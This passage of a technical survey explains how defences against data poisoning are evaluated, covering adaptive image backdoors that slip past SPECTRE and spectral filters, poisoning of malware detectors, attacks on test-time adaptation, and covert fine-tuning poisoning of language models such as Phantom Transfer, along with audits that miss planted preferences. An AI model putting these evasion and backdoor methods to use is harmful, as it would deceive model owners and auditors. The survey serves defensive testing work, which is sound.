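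Activation clustering and SCAn also missed the ordinary blend attack, so their failure against the adaptive version provides little evidence about the new method. SPECTRE is the clearest comparison, because it removed almost all of the ordinary blend images but few of the adaptive ones. For the patch attack, Qi and colleagues ran a control with the same four patches but without the correctly labelled images. SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the poison in the control and none in the full attack, while activation clustering removed none in either.

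These failures happened even though the spectral filter and SPECTRE were given a figure for how much poison to expect. The spectral filter also discarded about 4.5% of the clean data, because it removes examples from every class and only one class was poisoned.

A high removal rate does not show that a filter has stopped an attack. In another attack that Qi and colleagues tested, the trigger varied from image to image. The spectral filter removed 87.8% of the poisoned images on average, leaving about 18, but the backdoor still worked 72.4% of the time. A tester therefore has to retrain the network and try the trigger on it.

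### The cost of staying hidden

Correctly labelled images make the adaptive blend attack harder to detect but less effective. The table shows Qi and colleagues' results when they varied the number of correctly labelled images and kept the number of mislabelled images at 150.

| Correctly labelled images with the trigger | Success without a filter | Poison removed by SPECTRE | Success after SPECTRE |
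|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| 200 | 74.1% | 0% | 78.2% |
| 300 | 65.6% | 0% | 57.9% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0% | 62.8% |

Against SPECTRE, the attacker does best with about 150 to 200 correctly labelled images. Beyond that, SPECTRE finds no poison, and adding more of these images only weakens the backdoor. The remaining variation in the last column is probably due to differences between training runs.

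The attack also needs its weaker, varied triggers. When the attacker used the full trigger in training as well, success fell to 52.1% without a filter and 32.5% after SPECTRE. Using less poison in the ordinary blend attack is not an adequate substitute for the new design. With only 50 images, that attack worked 69.7% of the time without a filter but 8.7% after SPECTRE. The adaptive attacks became much easier to detect with 1,000 mislabelled images, because the trigger was common enough for the network to learn a strong response to it again.

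Results on other data and networks were more mixed. On German traffic signs, the spectral filter removed 74.4% of the mislabelled images in the adaptive patch attack but also discarded about a quarter of the clean data. SPECTRE removed none of the mislabelled images, though it also missed three ordinary attacks on the same dataset. With a larger network on CIFAR-10, the spectral filter removed over half of the poison in both adaptive attacks.

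The attacks leave some difference between poisoned and clean features, which Qi and colleagues found by using the true labels to fit the best straight boundary between the two groups. A better filter might be able to use this difference. Defences that don't rely on clusters can also work. One of these, Neural Cleanse, searches for a small change that makes the network assign every image to the same class. It reduced the success rate of the adaptive patch attack to 2.2%, but that of the adaptive blend attack only to 72.4%.

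### Malware detectors that ask for help

The attacks of Qi and colleagues need wrong labels on some images, which an attacker often cannot arrange. In the malware study by Yang and colleagues, people check every label before the system retrains. In most of the tests, analysts inspect the 500 programs that the drift detector ranks as most unfamiliar and block any malware they find. Those 500 come from a month's total of 6,212 Windows programs or 4,103 Android apps.

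Because the system retrains on the most unfamiliar samples, the attacker's harmless programs have to look unfamiliar to enter the training set. After retraining, malware with the same trigger has to look familiar, or analysts will inspect it. The experiments test the first requirement less well than the second, because every sample added for retraining was poison and the attacker's programs did not have to compete with unfamiliar programs from honest sources.

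The attacker knows a random 10% of the malware and 10% of the harmless programs in the original training set, but not the models, so they compute the trigger on surrogate models. The trigger has to leave the program working, so the attacker may only increase feature values, for example by making a file larger. For Windows programs, only 17 of the 2,381 features are safe to change.

Yang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the malware got past both the classifier and the drift detector. They ran the test with two detectors that use different measures of how familiar an input is.

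CADE's network, an autoencoder, learns to compress and reconstruct programs. Its training also pulls programs of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. For each class $i$, CADE measures the distance $d_i$ between a program's compressed form and the class centre, and compares it with the median distance $\tilde d_i$ for training programs:

$$A_i = \frac{|d_i-\tilde d_i|}{b\,\tilde d_i}$$

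where $b$ is a constant. The OOD score is the smallest $A_i$, so a program counts as familiar if it is typical of either class.

Transcendent measures how far a program lies from the boundary between the classes. A new program's p-value for a class is the share of that class's training programs that fit the class no better than the new program does. The familiarity score is the p-value for the predicted class multiplied by one minus the highest p-value for any other class. A program with p-values of 0.6 for "harmless" and 0.05 for "malware" scores $0.6 \times 0.95 = 0.57$. Transcendent sends programs with low scores to the analysts.

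### When larger changes help the attacker

A one-dimensional example shows how the two detectors differ. Suppose typical malware lies at −3, typical harmless programs lie at 3, and the classifier calls anything above zero harmless. A simplified CADE accepts programs within two units of either point. If an attacker moves malware from −3 to 0.5, it fools the classifier, but CADE flags it because it lies too far from both points. At 3, it fools both the classifier and CADE. At 6, the classifier is even more confident that it is harmless, but CADE flags it because it is more than two units past the typical harmless programs. Transcendent would accept it at 6 because it is far from the boundary on the harmless side.

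Yang and colleagues found this pattern when they altered malware without poisoning the training data. With a trigger computed on a surrogate classifier, raising the limit on the size of the change from 0.25 to 1 increased the success rate against the Windows classifier alone from 77.7% to 100%. Against the classifier and CADE together, the success rate could fall once the changes were large. The autoencoder's training data did not include such large feature values, and it placed the altered programs away from the centre of the harmless programs.

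The best surrogate also depended on the detector. As changes grew large, triggers computed on a surrogate classifier lost effectiveness against CADE faster than triggers designed to move malware toward the harmless centre of a surrogate autoencoder. Against Transcendent, the surrogate classifier could do better, because moving malware deep into the harmless side gets it past both the classifier and the detector. Joint success on Windows programs was much higher still when Transcendent used the malware classifier's own features. Those features do not force the two classes far apart, so the attacker did not have to move the malware as far.

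### When more poison gets in the way

A different conflict appears when the attacker poisons the retraining data. Yang and colleagues argue that the space around the centre of the harmless programs becomes crowded, and the retrained autoencoder moves programs with the trigger away from that centre, including the malware the attacker wants to hide.

For triggers aimed at the harmless centre of a small surrogate autoencoder, increasing the poison from 100 to 1,000 Windows programs raised success against the classifier alone from 87.1% to 91.3%. But joint success against the classifier and the filter could fall, whether the filter was CADE or Transcendent using the autoencoder's features.

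Designing a trigger to move malware towards the centre of the harmless apps can therefore be counterproductive. In a test with 4,000 poisoned Android apps and an autoencoder that compressed each app to eight numbers, malware with such a trigger ended up 2.18 units from the centre on average. The average was 0.87 units with a trigger that was computed on a surrogate classifier and ignored the centre.

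The distances do not always fit the crowding explanation. With the surrogate classifier's trigger, the average distance in the same autoencoder fell from 1.03 to 0.87 as the number of poisoned apps increased from 500 to 4,000. Yang and colleagues inferred the cause from such distances and did not run the more direct test of repeating the attack without the reconstruction requirement.

### Finding the attacker's best compromise

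A detector makes the attacker's task harder if changes that strengthen the attack on the learner also make the detector more likely to flag the input. CADE does this when large changes or many poisoned programs push malware away from the centre of the harmless programs. A detector that measures distance from the learner's decision boundary adds less difficulty, because changes that push an input further into the wrong class also make the detector less likely to flag it.

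Qi and colleagues avoid part of the conflict by using a weak trigger while the filters inspect the training data and a strong one when the attacker uses the backdoor. The conflict returns if inputs are also checked after deployment. They tested one such check, STRIP, which blends each incoming image with clean ones and flags it if the prediction stays unusually stable. STRIP also flagged 10% of clean images. The joint success rates in the last column below are estimates that assume STRIP is equally likely to catch successful and unsuccessful attempts.

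| Test-time trigger in the adaptive patch attack | Success without STRIP | Caught by STRIP | Estimated joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two solid patches | 97.5% | 99.0% | 1% |
| A different pair | 86.5% | 70.0% | 26% |
| The first pair, partly transparent | 59.7% | 35.0% | 39% |
| One patch | 25.6% | 5.3% | 24% |

The trigger that works best without STRIP is almost useless once STRIP is added, and a trigger that fails 40% of the time may be the most dangerous. A tester who tried only the strongest trigger would conclude that the filter stops nearly everything. The same problem arises with the amount of poison and the size of the changes to malware, so the tester needs to vary each of these and report the highest joint success against the filter and the learner.

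## Testing models that adapt to unlabelled inputs

In the malware study by Yang and colleagues, people checked every label before the system retrained. Many deployed models have nobody to do this. If fog settles in front of a traffic camera, the camera's model receives thousands of unfamiliar images without labels. *Test-time adaptation* means updating a deployed model on the unlabelled inputs it processes. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, but some researchers also update language models at test time. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) examines this practice.

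Adaptation can greatly improve accuracy. A standard test, CIFAR10-C, adds fog, blur, noise and other corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images. In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) found that a classifier got 43.81% of these images wrong without adapting and 19.72% wrong with TENT, a simple adaptation method. The error rate without adapting is also a baseline for judging attacks, because poison that pushes the error above 43.81% makes adapting worse than leaving the model unchanged.

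### How a model adapts without labels

TENT works on a network's batch normalisation layers, which put each internal feature on a common scale. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *MedBN*, write the operation as

$$z' = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}} + \beta$$

where $z$ is the feature's value, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are its mean and variance, $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned parameters. An ordinary network keeps the mean and variance from its training data. An adapting network recomputes them from the current batch of inputs. If fog shifts a feature in every image by the same amount, subtracting the new mean cancels the shift.

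TENT also adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ with a gradient descent step that lowers the entropy of the network's predictions, making the network more confident in the answers it already scores highest. This helps if most of those answers are right, but it reinforces the wrong ones.

The usual gate for such a model is an entropy threshold, which lets it learn only from inputs it classifies confidently. Su and colleagues set the limit at $0.05\ln K$ for $K$ classes, or 0.115 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. An input passes only if the network assigns at least about 98% of the probability to one class.

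Unlike a feature-distance gate, this gate partly limits the size of each step. With two classes and a confidence of $p$, an input pulls on the model's log-odds with a strength of

$$p(1-p)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is 0.22 at 80% confidence and 0.08 at 98%. The accepted inputs therefore pull weakly, but each one pushes the model further towards its current answer. An attacker who can make the model confidently wrong can send many of them.

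Inputs that the entropy threshold rejects still affect the results for the other inputs in the batch, unless the system repeats the calculation without them. The network has to process the batch before it can calculate any entropies, and it does so using the mean and variance of the whole batch, including the inputs that are later rejected.

### Interference within a batch

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) exploited these shared statistics in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*. Their Distribution Invading Attack (DIA) adds malicious images to a batch to make the model misclassify someone else's unaltered image. The attacker faces a two-level problem like the one Koh and colleagues studied, but with adaptation in place of training. Because adaptation usually takes one small step per batch, Wu and colleagues mostly ignored the change in the parameters and optimised the effect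 on the batch statistics. When 5% of the images in a batch were malicious, the attack made the model give a chosen image a chosen wrong label more than 92% of the time on ImageNet-C, a larger set of corrupted photographs.

For example, suppose a feature has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one across the honest images, and 40 of the 200 images in a batch are malicious, each with a value of 10. The batch mean rises to 2 and the standard deviation to about 4.1. An honest image with a value of 1, which is above the honest average, is then normalised to about −0.24.

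Park and colleagues proposed using the median instead of the mean. They proved that a single input can move the mean by any amount, but that the median stays within the range of the honest values as long as fewer than half the inputs are malicious. In the example, if the honest values follow a bell curve, the median moves only to about 0.32.

They tested this with a targeted version of DIA on CIFAR10-C, again with 40 malicious images in each batch of 200. The attacker knew the model, the defence and the other images in the batch, and could submit any valid image. The table shows how often the model gave the targeted image the attacker's chosen label.

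| Adaptation method | Success with the mean | Success with the median |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputes batch statistics only | 83.91% | 19.16% |
| TENT | 72.36% | 18.36% |
| ETA, which adds an entropy threshold | 75.07% | 18.00% |

The attack was most successful against the model that only recomputed its statistics, so it does not depend on the model learning anything lasting. This explains why the entropy threshold did not help, and the malicious images tended to have low entropy anyway. In a test of two filters, one based on entropy and one on confidence, these images made up at least 15% of the accepted inputs, compared with 20% of the original batch.

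A tester can separate this interference from poisoning by classifying the same honest images twice, once alongside the attacker's images and once in a later clean batch. Errors that disappear in the clean batch came from the shared statistics. Wu and colleagues note that methods that adapt to one input at a time avoid this interference but usually perform worse.

The median protects only part of the calculation, because Park and colleagues still use an average for the variance, and extreme values can inflate an average without limit. In the example, the standard deviation around the median is about 4.4, so the honest value of 1 becomes 0.15. It keeps the right sign but loses most of its size. Park and colleagues also tried a median for the spread, which defended well but substantially reduced accuracy.

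Their test of an adaptive attack is weak evidence. They added a term that kept the median of the malicious inputs close to that of the honest ones, and the attack's success rate against TENT with the median fell from 18.36% to 7.47%. An attacker who knows the defence can always use the ordinary attack, so a well-designed adaptive attack should do at least as well. The added term weakened the attack even against a model without the defence, where the success rate fell from 72.36% to 31.87%.

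Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) got much better results against the median in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*. Their attack makes the model give a chosen label to any image that contains a trigger, such as a small patch. This resembles a backdoor, but the attacker needs no access to the training data. The attacker submits altered images that share a batch with the victims' images. The trigger gets into the victims' images separately, perhaps as a sticker on a real object.

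The attacker cannot see the victims' images, so the altered images have to work in many different batches. To find images that do, the attacker repeatedly splits a private collection at random into stand-ins for victims' images, stand-ins for honest users' images, and images to alter. The attacker then adjusts the last group until the model gives the first group the chosen label and the second its normal predictions. On CIFAR-10-C, with a wave pattern as the trigger, the attack succeeded 89.59% of the time against TENT and 90.21% against EATA, which uses an entropy threshold. Without the attack, about 3% of images with the trigger received the chosen label. The altered images had even lower entropy than honest users' images.

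The attack still succeeded about 80% of the time when the model used medians. Nguyen and Nguyen attribute the median's apparent strength to *gradient masking*, in which a defence hides the slope an attacker would follow but leaves the weakness in place. A small change to any value other than the median doesn't move the median, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. Nguyen and Nguyen therefore computed their attack on a copy of the model that used means, and it also worked on the model that used medians. Their 80% and Park and colleagues' 18% come from different attacks, and only Nguyen and Nguyen's relies on a trigger in the victim's image. Tests of the median should still include attacks computed on an undefended copy of the model.

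### An attacker who sees only their own inputs

*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) introduced TePA, an attack that needs less access than DIA. The attacker trains a surrogate model independently, uses it to generate poisoned inputs without querying the target, and then submits them.

Su and colleagues argue that both attacks rest on unrealistic assumptions and may exaggerate the risk. In DIA, the attacker reads the model's current parameters, even though the operator's servers update them with every batch. The attacker also sees other users' images, which a normal service would keep private. In TePA, the attacker delivers all the poison before any honest user arrives.

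Su and colleagues propose rules under which the attacker knows the model as it was before adaptation, which is plausible if the operator started from a public one. The attacker cannot read the model's current parameters or see anyone else's inputs. All the attacker's inputs together can make up only a fixed share of the stream. The poisoned inputs arrive in separate batches between benign ones, so the attack has to damage the parameters in a way that lasts into later batches.

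Their attacker starts with the public model as a surrogate and keeps it up to date. After each poisoned batch, the attacker trains the surrogate to reproduce the class probabilities that the target returned. If $h$ is the target's prediction and $\hat h$ the surrogate's, the training minimises

$$\tfrac12\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(h(x)\,\|\,\hat h(x)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat h(x)\,\|\,h(x)\big)\Big]$$

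where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The attacker then designs the next batch on the surrogate, without sending trial inputs to the target.

Keeping the surrogate up to date made the attack much more effective. In one attack on EATA, the error on other users' images was 23.28% with poison from the unchanged public model, 45.20% with poison from the updated surrogate, and 52.32% with poison from the target's actual parameters. A service that returned labels without probabilities would give the attacker less information, but Su and colleagues did not test this.

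They used the surrogate for two kinds of attack. The *high-entropy attack* alters an image until the model is unsure which of the wrong classes it belongs to. The attacker sets the target probability of the true class to zero and divides the probability equally among the other classes. Su and colleagues argue that such uncertain inputs cause large updates. An entropy threshold should remove most of them, since a prediction spread evenly over nine of ten classes has an entropy of 2.2, far above the limit of 0.115.

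The *low-entropy attack* makes the model confident in a wrong class, so the input passes the threshold. A basic version tends to push every image into the same class. The model then either collapses and predicts that class for everything or, if it gives less weight to repetitive inputs, learns little from the poisoned images. Su and colleagues avoid this by pairing each true class with a different wrong class, chosen to match the mistakes the model already tends to make.

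### Why poison with normal features does more damage

Both attacks include a term that keeps the features of a poisoned image similar to those of the clean image it came from. For several intermediate layers $l$ of the network, the attacker summarises the clean features by their mean $\mu_l$ and covariance $\Sigma_l$, does the same for the poisoned features, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \lambda_l\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu_l,\Sigma_l)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(\tilde\mu_l,\tilde\Sigma_l)\big)$$

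where the tildes mark the poisoned image and $\mathcal{N}$ is a bell-shaped distribution. The weights $\lambda_l$ start at zero and grow in proportion to the remaining difference, so the term discourages large differences without demanding an exact match.

This restriction strengthened the attack, although a restriction like this would normally weaken one, as the distance limit did for Frederickson and colleagues. The table shows the error on other users' images in CIFAR10-C when the poison was designed on the updated surrogate.

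| Attack | TENT, without the term | TENT, with it | EATA, without the term | EATA, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-entropy | 20.22% | 54.07% | 20.16% | 45.20% |
| High-entropy | 72.77% | 73.86% | 21.93% | 29.73% |

EATA's error without any attack was 18.03%, so the low-entropy attack cost about 2 percentage points without the feature term and 27 with it.

Restricting the poisoned images to normal features helps this attacker because they cannot see the honest images. DIA's attacker can measure the damage to honest images directly, but this one has to maximise the model's errors on the poisoned images instead. The easiest way to do that is to give the poisoned images features that honest images never have. The model then learns something wrong about a region where no honest input will fall. When the features stay normal, the model learns to connect ordinary features with wrong classes,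 so it also makes errors on other users' images. An attacker who could measure the damage to honest images would gain nothing from the restriction, because they could already choose any poison it allows.

A gate that rejects images with unusual features would therefore catch the version of the low-entropy attack that barely works but might accept the effective version. Su and colleagues did not test such a gate, so its rejection rate is unknown. A gate that examines pixels directly might detect the poison, because the attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly five times the limit that Nguyen and Nguyen used. Su and colleagues point out, however, that the corruption already in the images makes these changes less noticeable.

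The feature term also depends on a good surrogate. When the attacker used the unchanged public model, adding the term to the high-entropy attack weakened it, reducing TENT's error from 63.00% to 37.27%.

*FedPoisonTTP* (2025) applies a similar feature constraint to a setting where many devices adapt separately and combine their updates. An attack based on a surrogate was still effective, but one with full access did more damage. Combining the updates more often made both attacks stronger.

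### Damage to other users

Su and colleagues report an "attack success rate", which they define as the share of honest users' images that the model misclassifies. This includes mistakes the model would have made without an attack, so readers need the error rate without an attack for comparison. In the main tests on CIFAR10-C, poisoned inputs made up half the stream and arrived at regular intervals.

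| Method | How it limits learning | No attack | High-entropy attack | Low-entropy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | No special protection | 19.72% | 73.86% | 54.07% |
| RPL | A loss that tolerates some wrong labels | 21.00% | 72.40% | 51.99% |
| EATA | Entropy threshold, penalty for forgetting | 18.03% | 29.73% | 45.20% |
| TTAC | Keeps features close to the training data | 17.41% | 18.67% | 34.00% |
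| SAR | Entropy threshold, updates chosen for stability | 18.94% | 24.56% | 26.80% |
| CoTTA | Augmentation, slow averaging, random resets | 16.46% | 17.54% | 18.12% |
| ROID | Keeps mixing in the original parameters | 16.37% | 17.00% | 19.06% |

Both attacks left TENT and RPL with a higher error than the unadapted model's 43.81%. The low-entropy attack also left EATA slightly worse than that baseline. The other four methods still had a lower error than the unadapted model despite the poison.

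Comparing against the unadapted model can lead to different conclusions on other data. On ImageNet-C, the high-entropy attack raised TENT's error from 63.49% to 78.03%, which was still lower than the unadapted model's 82.08%. On CIFAR100-C, TENT's error was 60.25% even without an attack, compared with 46.23% for the unadapted model. Comparing only the clean and attacked versions of TENT would not show that adaptation was already doing harm.

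An attacker who controls half the stream is unusually powerful, but smaller shares also caused damage. With 10% of the stream, the high-entropy attack raised TENT's error from 20.72% to 39.20%. The low-entropy attack raised EATA's error from 17.99% to only 22.20% with 10% of the stream, but to 28.29% with 20%.

The error rates of CoTTA and ROID barely changed in the main tests, and Su and colleagues conclude that adaptation methods are more robust than earlier work suggested. Their results also show how much this robustness depends on the choice of attack. The high-entropy attack raised CoTTA's error by 4.7 percentage points when the attacker concentrated the poison in a short period, compared with 1.1 when the same amount was spread out. On ImageNet-C, an ordinary evasion method that maximises the model's error on each poisoned image harmed CoTTA more than either of the new attacks, raising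 its error from 63.02% to 68.83%.

### Defences and the attacks they faced

Su and colleagues added safeguards one at a time to plain entropy minimisation on CIFAR10-C to find out which ones matter. Augmentation requires the model to give consistent predictions for an image and randomly altered versions of it. Slow averaging keeps a second copy of the model, which moves 0.1% of the way towards the current parameters at each update, and uses that copy's predictions to guide learning. Random resets give each parameter a 1% chance of returning to its original value at each update.

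| Safeguards | Error under low-entropy attack | Error under high-entropy attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.07% | 73.86% |
| Entropy threshold | 46.24% | 35.86% |
| Threshold and augmentation | 24.01% | 20.05% |
| Threshold, augmentation and slow averaging | 20.22% | 19.76% |
| All of these and random resets | 20.41% | 20.30% |
| Random resets only | 29.68% | 50.68% |

The threshold removed more than half of the error under the high-entropy attack, but an attacker facing this gate would choose the low-entropy attack. The relevant drop in error is therefore from 73.86% to 46.24%, which is still higher than the error without adaptation. Augmentation made the largest difference to the low-entropy attack, and slow averaging reduced the error under both attacks to about 20%.

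That is close to TENT's clean error of 19.72%, but Su and colleagues do not give the clean error for each combination of safeguards. CoTTA, which uses several of the same safeguards, had a clean error of 16.46%, so the attacks may still have raised the full combination's error by a few percentage points.

The attacker was also not fully adapted to these defences. The surrogate learned from the defended model's answers, so it reflected some of the safeguards' effects. But the attacker's objective did not account for random augmentation or slow averaging, and Su and colleagues report no attack redesigned against the full combination. The 20% figure therefore shows how well the safeguards work against these two attacks, and a stronger attack could push the error higher.

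Nguyen and Nguyen tested their trigger attack on CoTTA, which keeps a slowly updated average of the model's weights, and found that the attack's success rate fell to about 13%. When they blurred, cropped and flipped the poisoned images before submitting them, the rate rose to about 41%. They suggest that poison which survives these changes pushes the model in a consistent direction, so its effects add up in the average. They did not optimise the attack against the averaging, so a higher success rate may be possible.

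Augmentation has a similar weakness. In *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, Koziak and Guo (2026) built SAFER, a defence that classifies an image together with four randomly altered copies, discards the version whose features agree least with the rest and combines the other predictions. They tested it on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, with attacks computed on a surrogate model. When every image in the stream was an attack, SAFER raised TENT's accuracy from 27.83% to 79.83%. JPEG compression alone achieved 75.82%.

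Koziak and Guo then tried an attack that took the random alterations into account, and SAFER's protection collapsed. The attacker averages the slope over many random alterations, then changes the image in a direction that works for most of them. Koziak and Guo acknowledge that their gains apply only to attackers who don't know about the alterations.

Their accuracy figures also measure something different from Su and colleagues' figures. Every image was under attack, so there were no honest users whose results could suffer, and a correct answer may mean only that the defence resisted evasion. Using medians in TENT did not help in this test, as one would expect when malicious inputs are no longer a minority. On paintings, accuracy was 4.57% with medians and 4.98% without them.

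An attack on Su and colleagues' full combination would need poisoned inputs that stay below the entropy threshold after random augmentation, and enough updates to move the slow average. If the attacker held the current parameters at a harmful position, the averaged copy would move about 10% of the way there in 100 updates and 63% in 1,000. A short test would therefore make slow averaging look safer than it is, so the test should run for at least a few thousand updates.

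## Testing language models that learn from user text

Besides teaching a language model a wrong label, a poisoned example can change the opinions the model expresses, the requests it refuses and how much of its training data it reveals. Companies commonly adapt a model to a task by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on chosen requests and answers. Some companies collect these examples from users. Researchers have also built models that update during a conversation.

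A natural familiarity score for text is *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts it. If $x$ consists of $n$ tokens (words or parts of words), its perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. A gate with a perplexity limit rejects random characters and strange trigger phrases but accepts fluent text on common subjects, even if that text would teach the model something its owner does not want.

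### Familiar text with an unwanted lesson

Suppose a model opens half of its answers with one phrase and half with another. An attacker submits only answers that open with the first phrase. Each has the same perplexity as an honest answer, but a model trained on enough of them will stop using the second phrase. This habit is harmless, but an attacker can teach a harmful one the same way.

*Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025) defines an attack as "pointwise undetectable" if every example follows the provider's rules and every answer is one that the model was already likely to give before fine-tuning. The model learns from a pattern across many examples, so a gate that scores them one at a time does not flag any of them.

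Checking the whole dataset helps only if the defender knows what to look for. If 550 of 1,000 answers open with a phrase that the defender expects in 500, the excess is about 3.2 standard deviations. That is strong evidence if the defender chose the phrase in advance, but a defender who checks 10,000 phrases would expect about 16 deviations at least this large in honest data.

### Phantom Transfer

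In 2025 researchers described *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from text unrelated to that trait. For example, a model can develop a liking for owls by training on strings of numbers written by an owl-loving model. The effect did not occur when the two models came from different families. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that works across families and uses ordinary text. The poisoned data are short answers to everyday requests, written by a model with a hidden liking for a target such as the United Kingdom. The answers contain no visible reference to the target and seem to teach only brevity.

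Draganov and colleagues measured an attack's success by asking the trained model 50 versions of a question about its favourite thing in a given category and counting how often it named the target. Models trained on clean data almost never did. Success with poisoned data varied widely. In one set of tests, Qwen3-14B named Ronald Reagan 96% of the time after one attack but Catholicism only 12% of the time after another.

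The main tests covered six defences that act on the data before training. The control removes 10% of the samples at random, to show how much the attack's success changes when a defence can't detect poison. Two filters compare word frequencies in the data with those in a reference dataset. Two other defences use a separate language model to judge the samples. The last has a model paraphrase every answer.

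The filters and judges each come in an uninformed version, for a defender who suspects poisoning but doesn't know the method or the target, and an informed version, for a defender who knows both. The informed word filter also has a clean version of the same dataset for comparison, and the informed judge receives a full description of the attack with examples.

Draganov and colleagues later added five more defences. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE are the feature filters that earlier tests applied to image backdoors. Isolation forest picks out samples that are easy to separate from the rest. The fifth defence is a classifier trained on real poisoned samples from all four attacks. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after each defence.

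| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency, uninformed | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency, informed | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Model judge, uninformed | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| Model judge, informed | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrasing | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
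| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Isolation forest | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |
| SPECTRE | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

Most of these defences did about as well as random removal. Paraphrasing cut the attack's success rate by half or more for three of the four targets, but did not help with the fourth. It worked less well on the larger GPT-4.1, where the success rate for the Reagan target fell from 80% to 60%. Draganov and colleagues describe even the strongest of the original six defences as producing only marginal reductions, which understates the effect of paraphrasing.

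The filters failed because they found very little of the poison. The word-frequency filters flagged between 4.1% and 5.4% of the poisoned samples, and the informed judge flagged at most 5.8%. The uninformed judge flagged at most 1.2% of the poisoned samples, but 7.8% of a clean dataset. The same kinds of filter did well against other attacks. Both uninformed filters caught every sample of a backdoor with an odd trigger word, and an informed judge caught every sample of two attacks rebuilt from *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs*.

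The experiment may make the defences look worse than they would be in practice. The attacker had already used a judge to discard suspicious samples, and the defender's judge was the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, so the informed judge was searching for samples that the model had largely removed already. An attacker could reasonably do this, but the experiment leaves open whether a different judge would find more.

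The datasets were also entirely poisoned. If a share $q$ of a dataset is poison and a filter removes a share $t$ of the poison and $f$ of the clean data, the share of poison left is

$$q' = \frac{q(1-t)}{q(1-t)+(1-q)(1-f)}$$

With $q = 0.4$, a filter that removes 90% of the poison and 5% of the clean data reduces the poisoned share to about 7%. With $q = 1$, all the remaining data are still poison. This matters because Phantom Transfer's success depends on the poisoned share. In a separate test, 2,000 poisoned samples among 5,000 were as effective as 4,000 among 10,000. Success after filtering a fully poisoned dataset is therefore weak evidence of how a good filter would perform on mixed data. This is especially true for the feature filters, which are designed to find a minority that differs from the rest of the data. The low detection rates of the word filters and judges are better evidence,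 because they do not depend on the mixture in the same way.

### Auditing the trained model

A model's owner can test for the effects of poisoned data even without finding the data itself. Draganov and colleagues asked the trained models direct questions, such as what their favourite thing was, and had GPT-5 review the answers. It flagged a problem in 100% of these tests on the pro-Reagan models and in 30% of tests on a clean model. Petri, an automated auditing framework in which one model questions the model being tested and another reviews the conversation, barely distinguished poisoned models from the clean one.

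The direct questions came close to asking about the planted preference, so an auditor who did not suspect one might not ask them. The questions were also much less effective against a backdoor version of the attack, in which the model favours Catholicism when a request mentions Reagan. Half of the training set for this version was clean, and the backdoor survived both the informed judge and paraphrasing.

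*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) tested more capable auditors on eight harmful fine-tunes and five benign ones. Each example in the harmful datasets was harmless on its own. Giving the auditors more tools raised the risk scores of the harmful models, but also of some benign ones. An audit therefore needs models fine-tuned on benign data for comparison, since that fine-tuning can change behaviour too.

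### Filters on mixed data

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested filters on a dataset closer to what an owner would face, with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 benign ones. Their attacker wants the trained model to reveal questions that other people contributed. The poisoned examples look like ordinary mathematics exchanges. From one model, Qwen2.5-14B, the attacker could recover 2.38% of the other contributors' questions almost word for word without poison and 8.44% with it. In a setting closer to an ordinary user's, where the attacker could only send requests to a chatbot and the chatbot wrote the answers, the figure was 3.49%.

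Three text anomaly detectors and a model judge then searched for the poison. Each detector examined the requests, the answers and the two together, and flagged the most unusual 2% of the distinct texts. Furukawa and Oprea report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged examples that are poison) with recall (the share of poison flagged) and is 1 for a perfect filter.

The best F1 score was 0.378, from a detector called CVDD when it examined only the answers. Its precision was 0.369 and its recall 0.388, which is consistent with finding 38 of 98 distinct poisoned answers and raising 65 false alarms. Most other detector configurations found no poison. The judge found 4% of the poison, but its precision implies that it flagged nearly 5% of the whole dataset, so choosing the same number of examples at random would have worked about as well.

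The CVDD result is much better than chance, and a defender with time to check 103 answers by hand might find it useful. But the detector did this well only when it was run on the answers alone. It found nothing in the requests, and its recall was only 0.143 on requests and answers together. A defender would not know in advance which of the three to use. Furukawa and Oprea also did not optimise their poison against any detector, so CVDD may score below 0.378 against an attacker who does.

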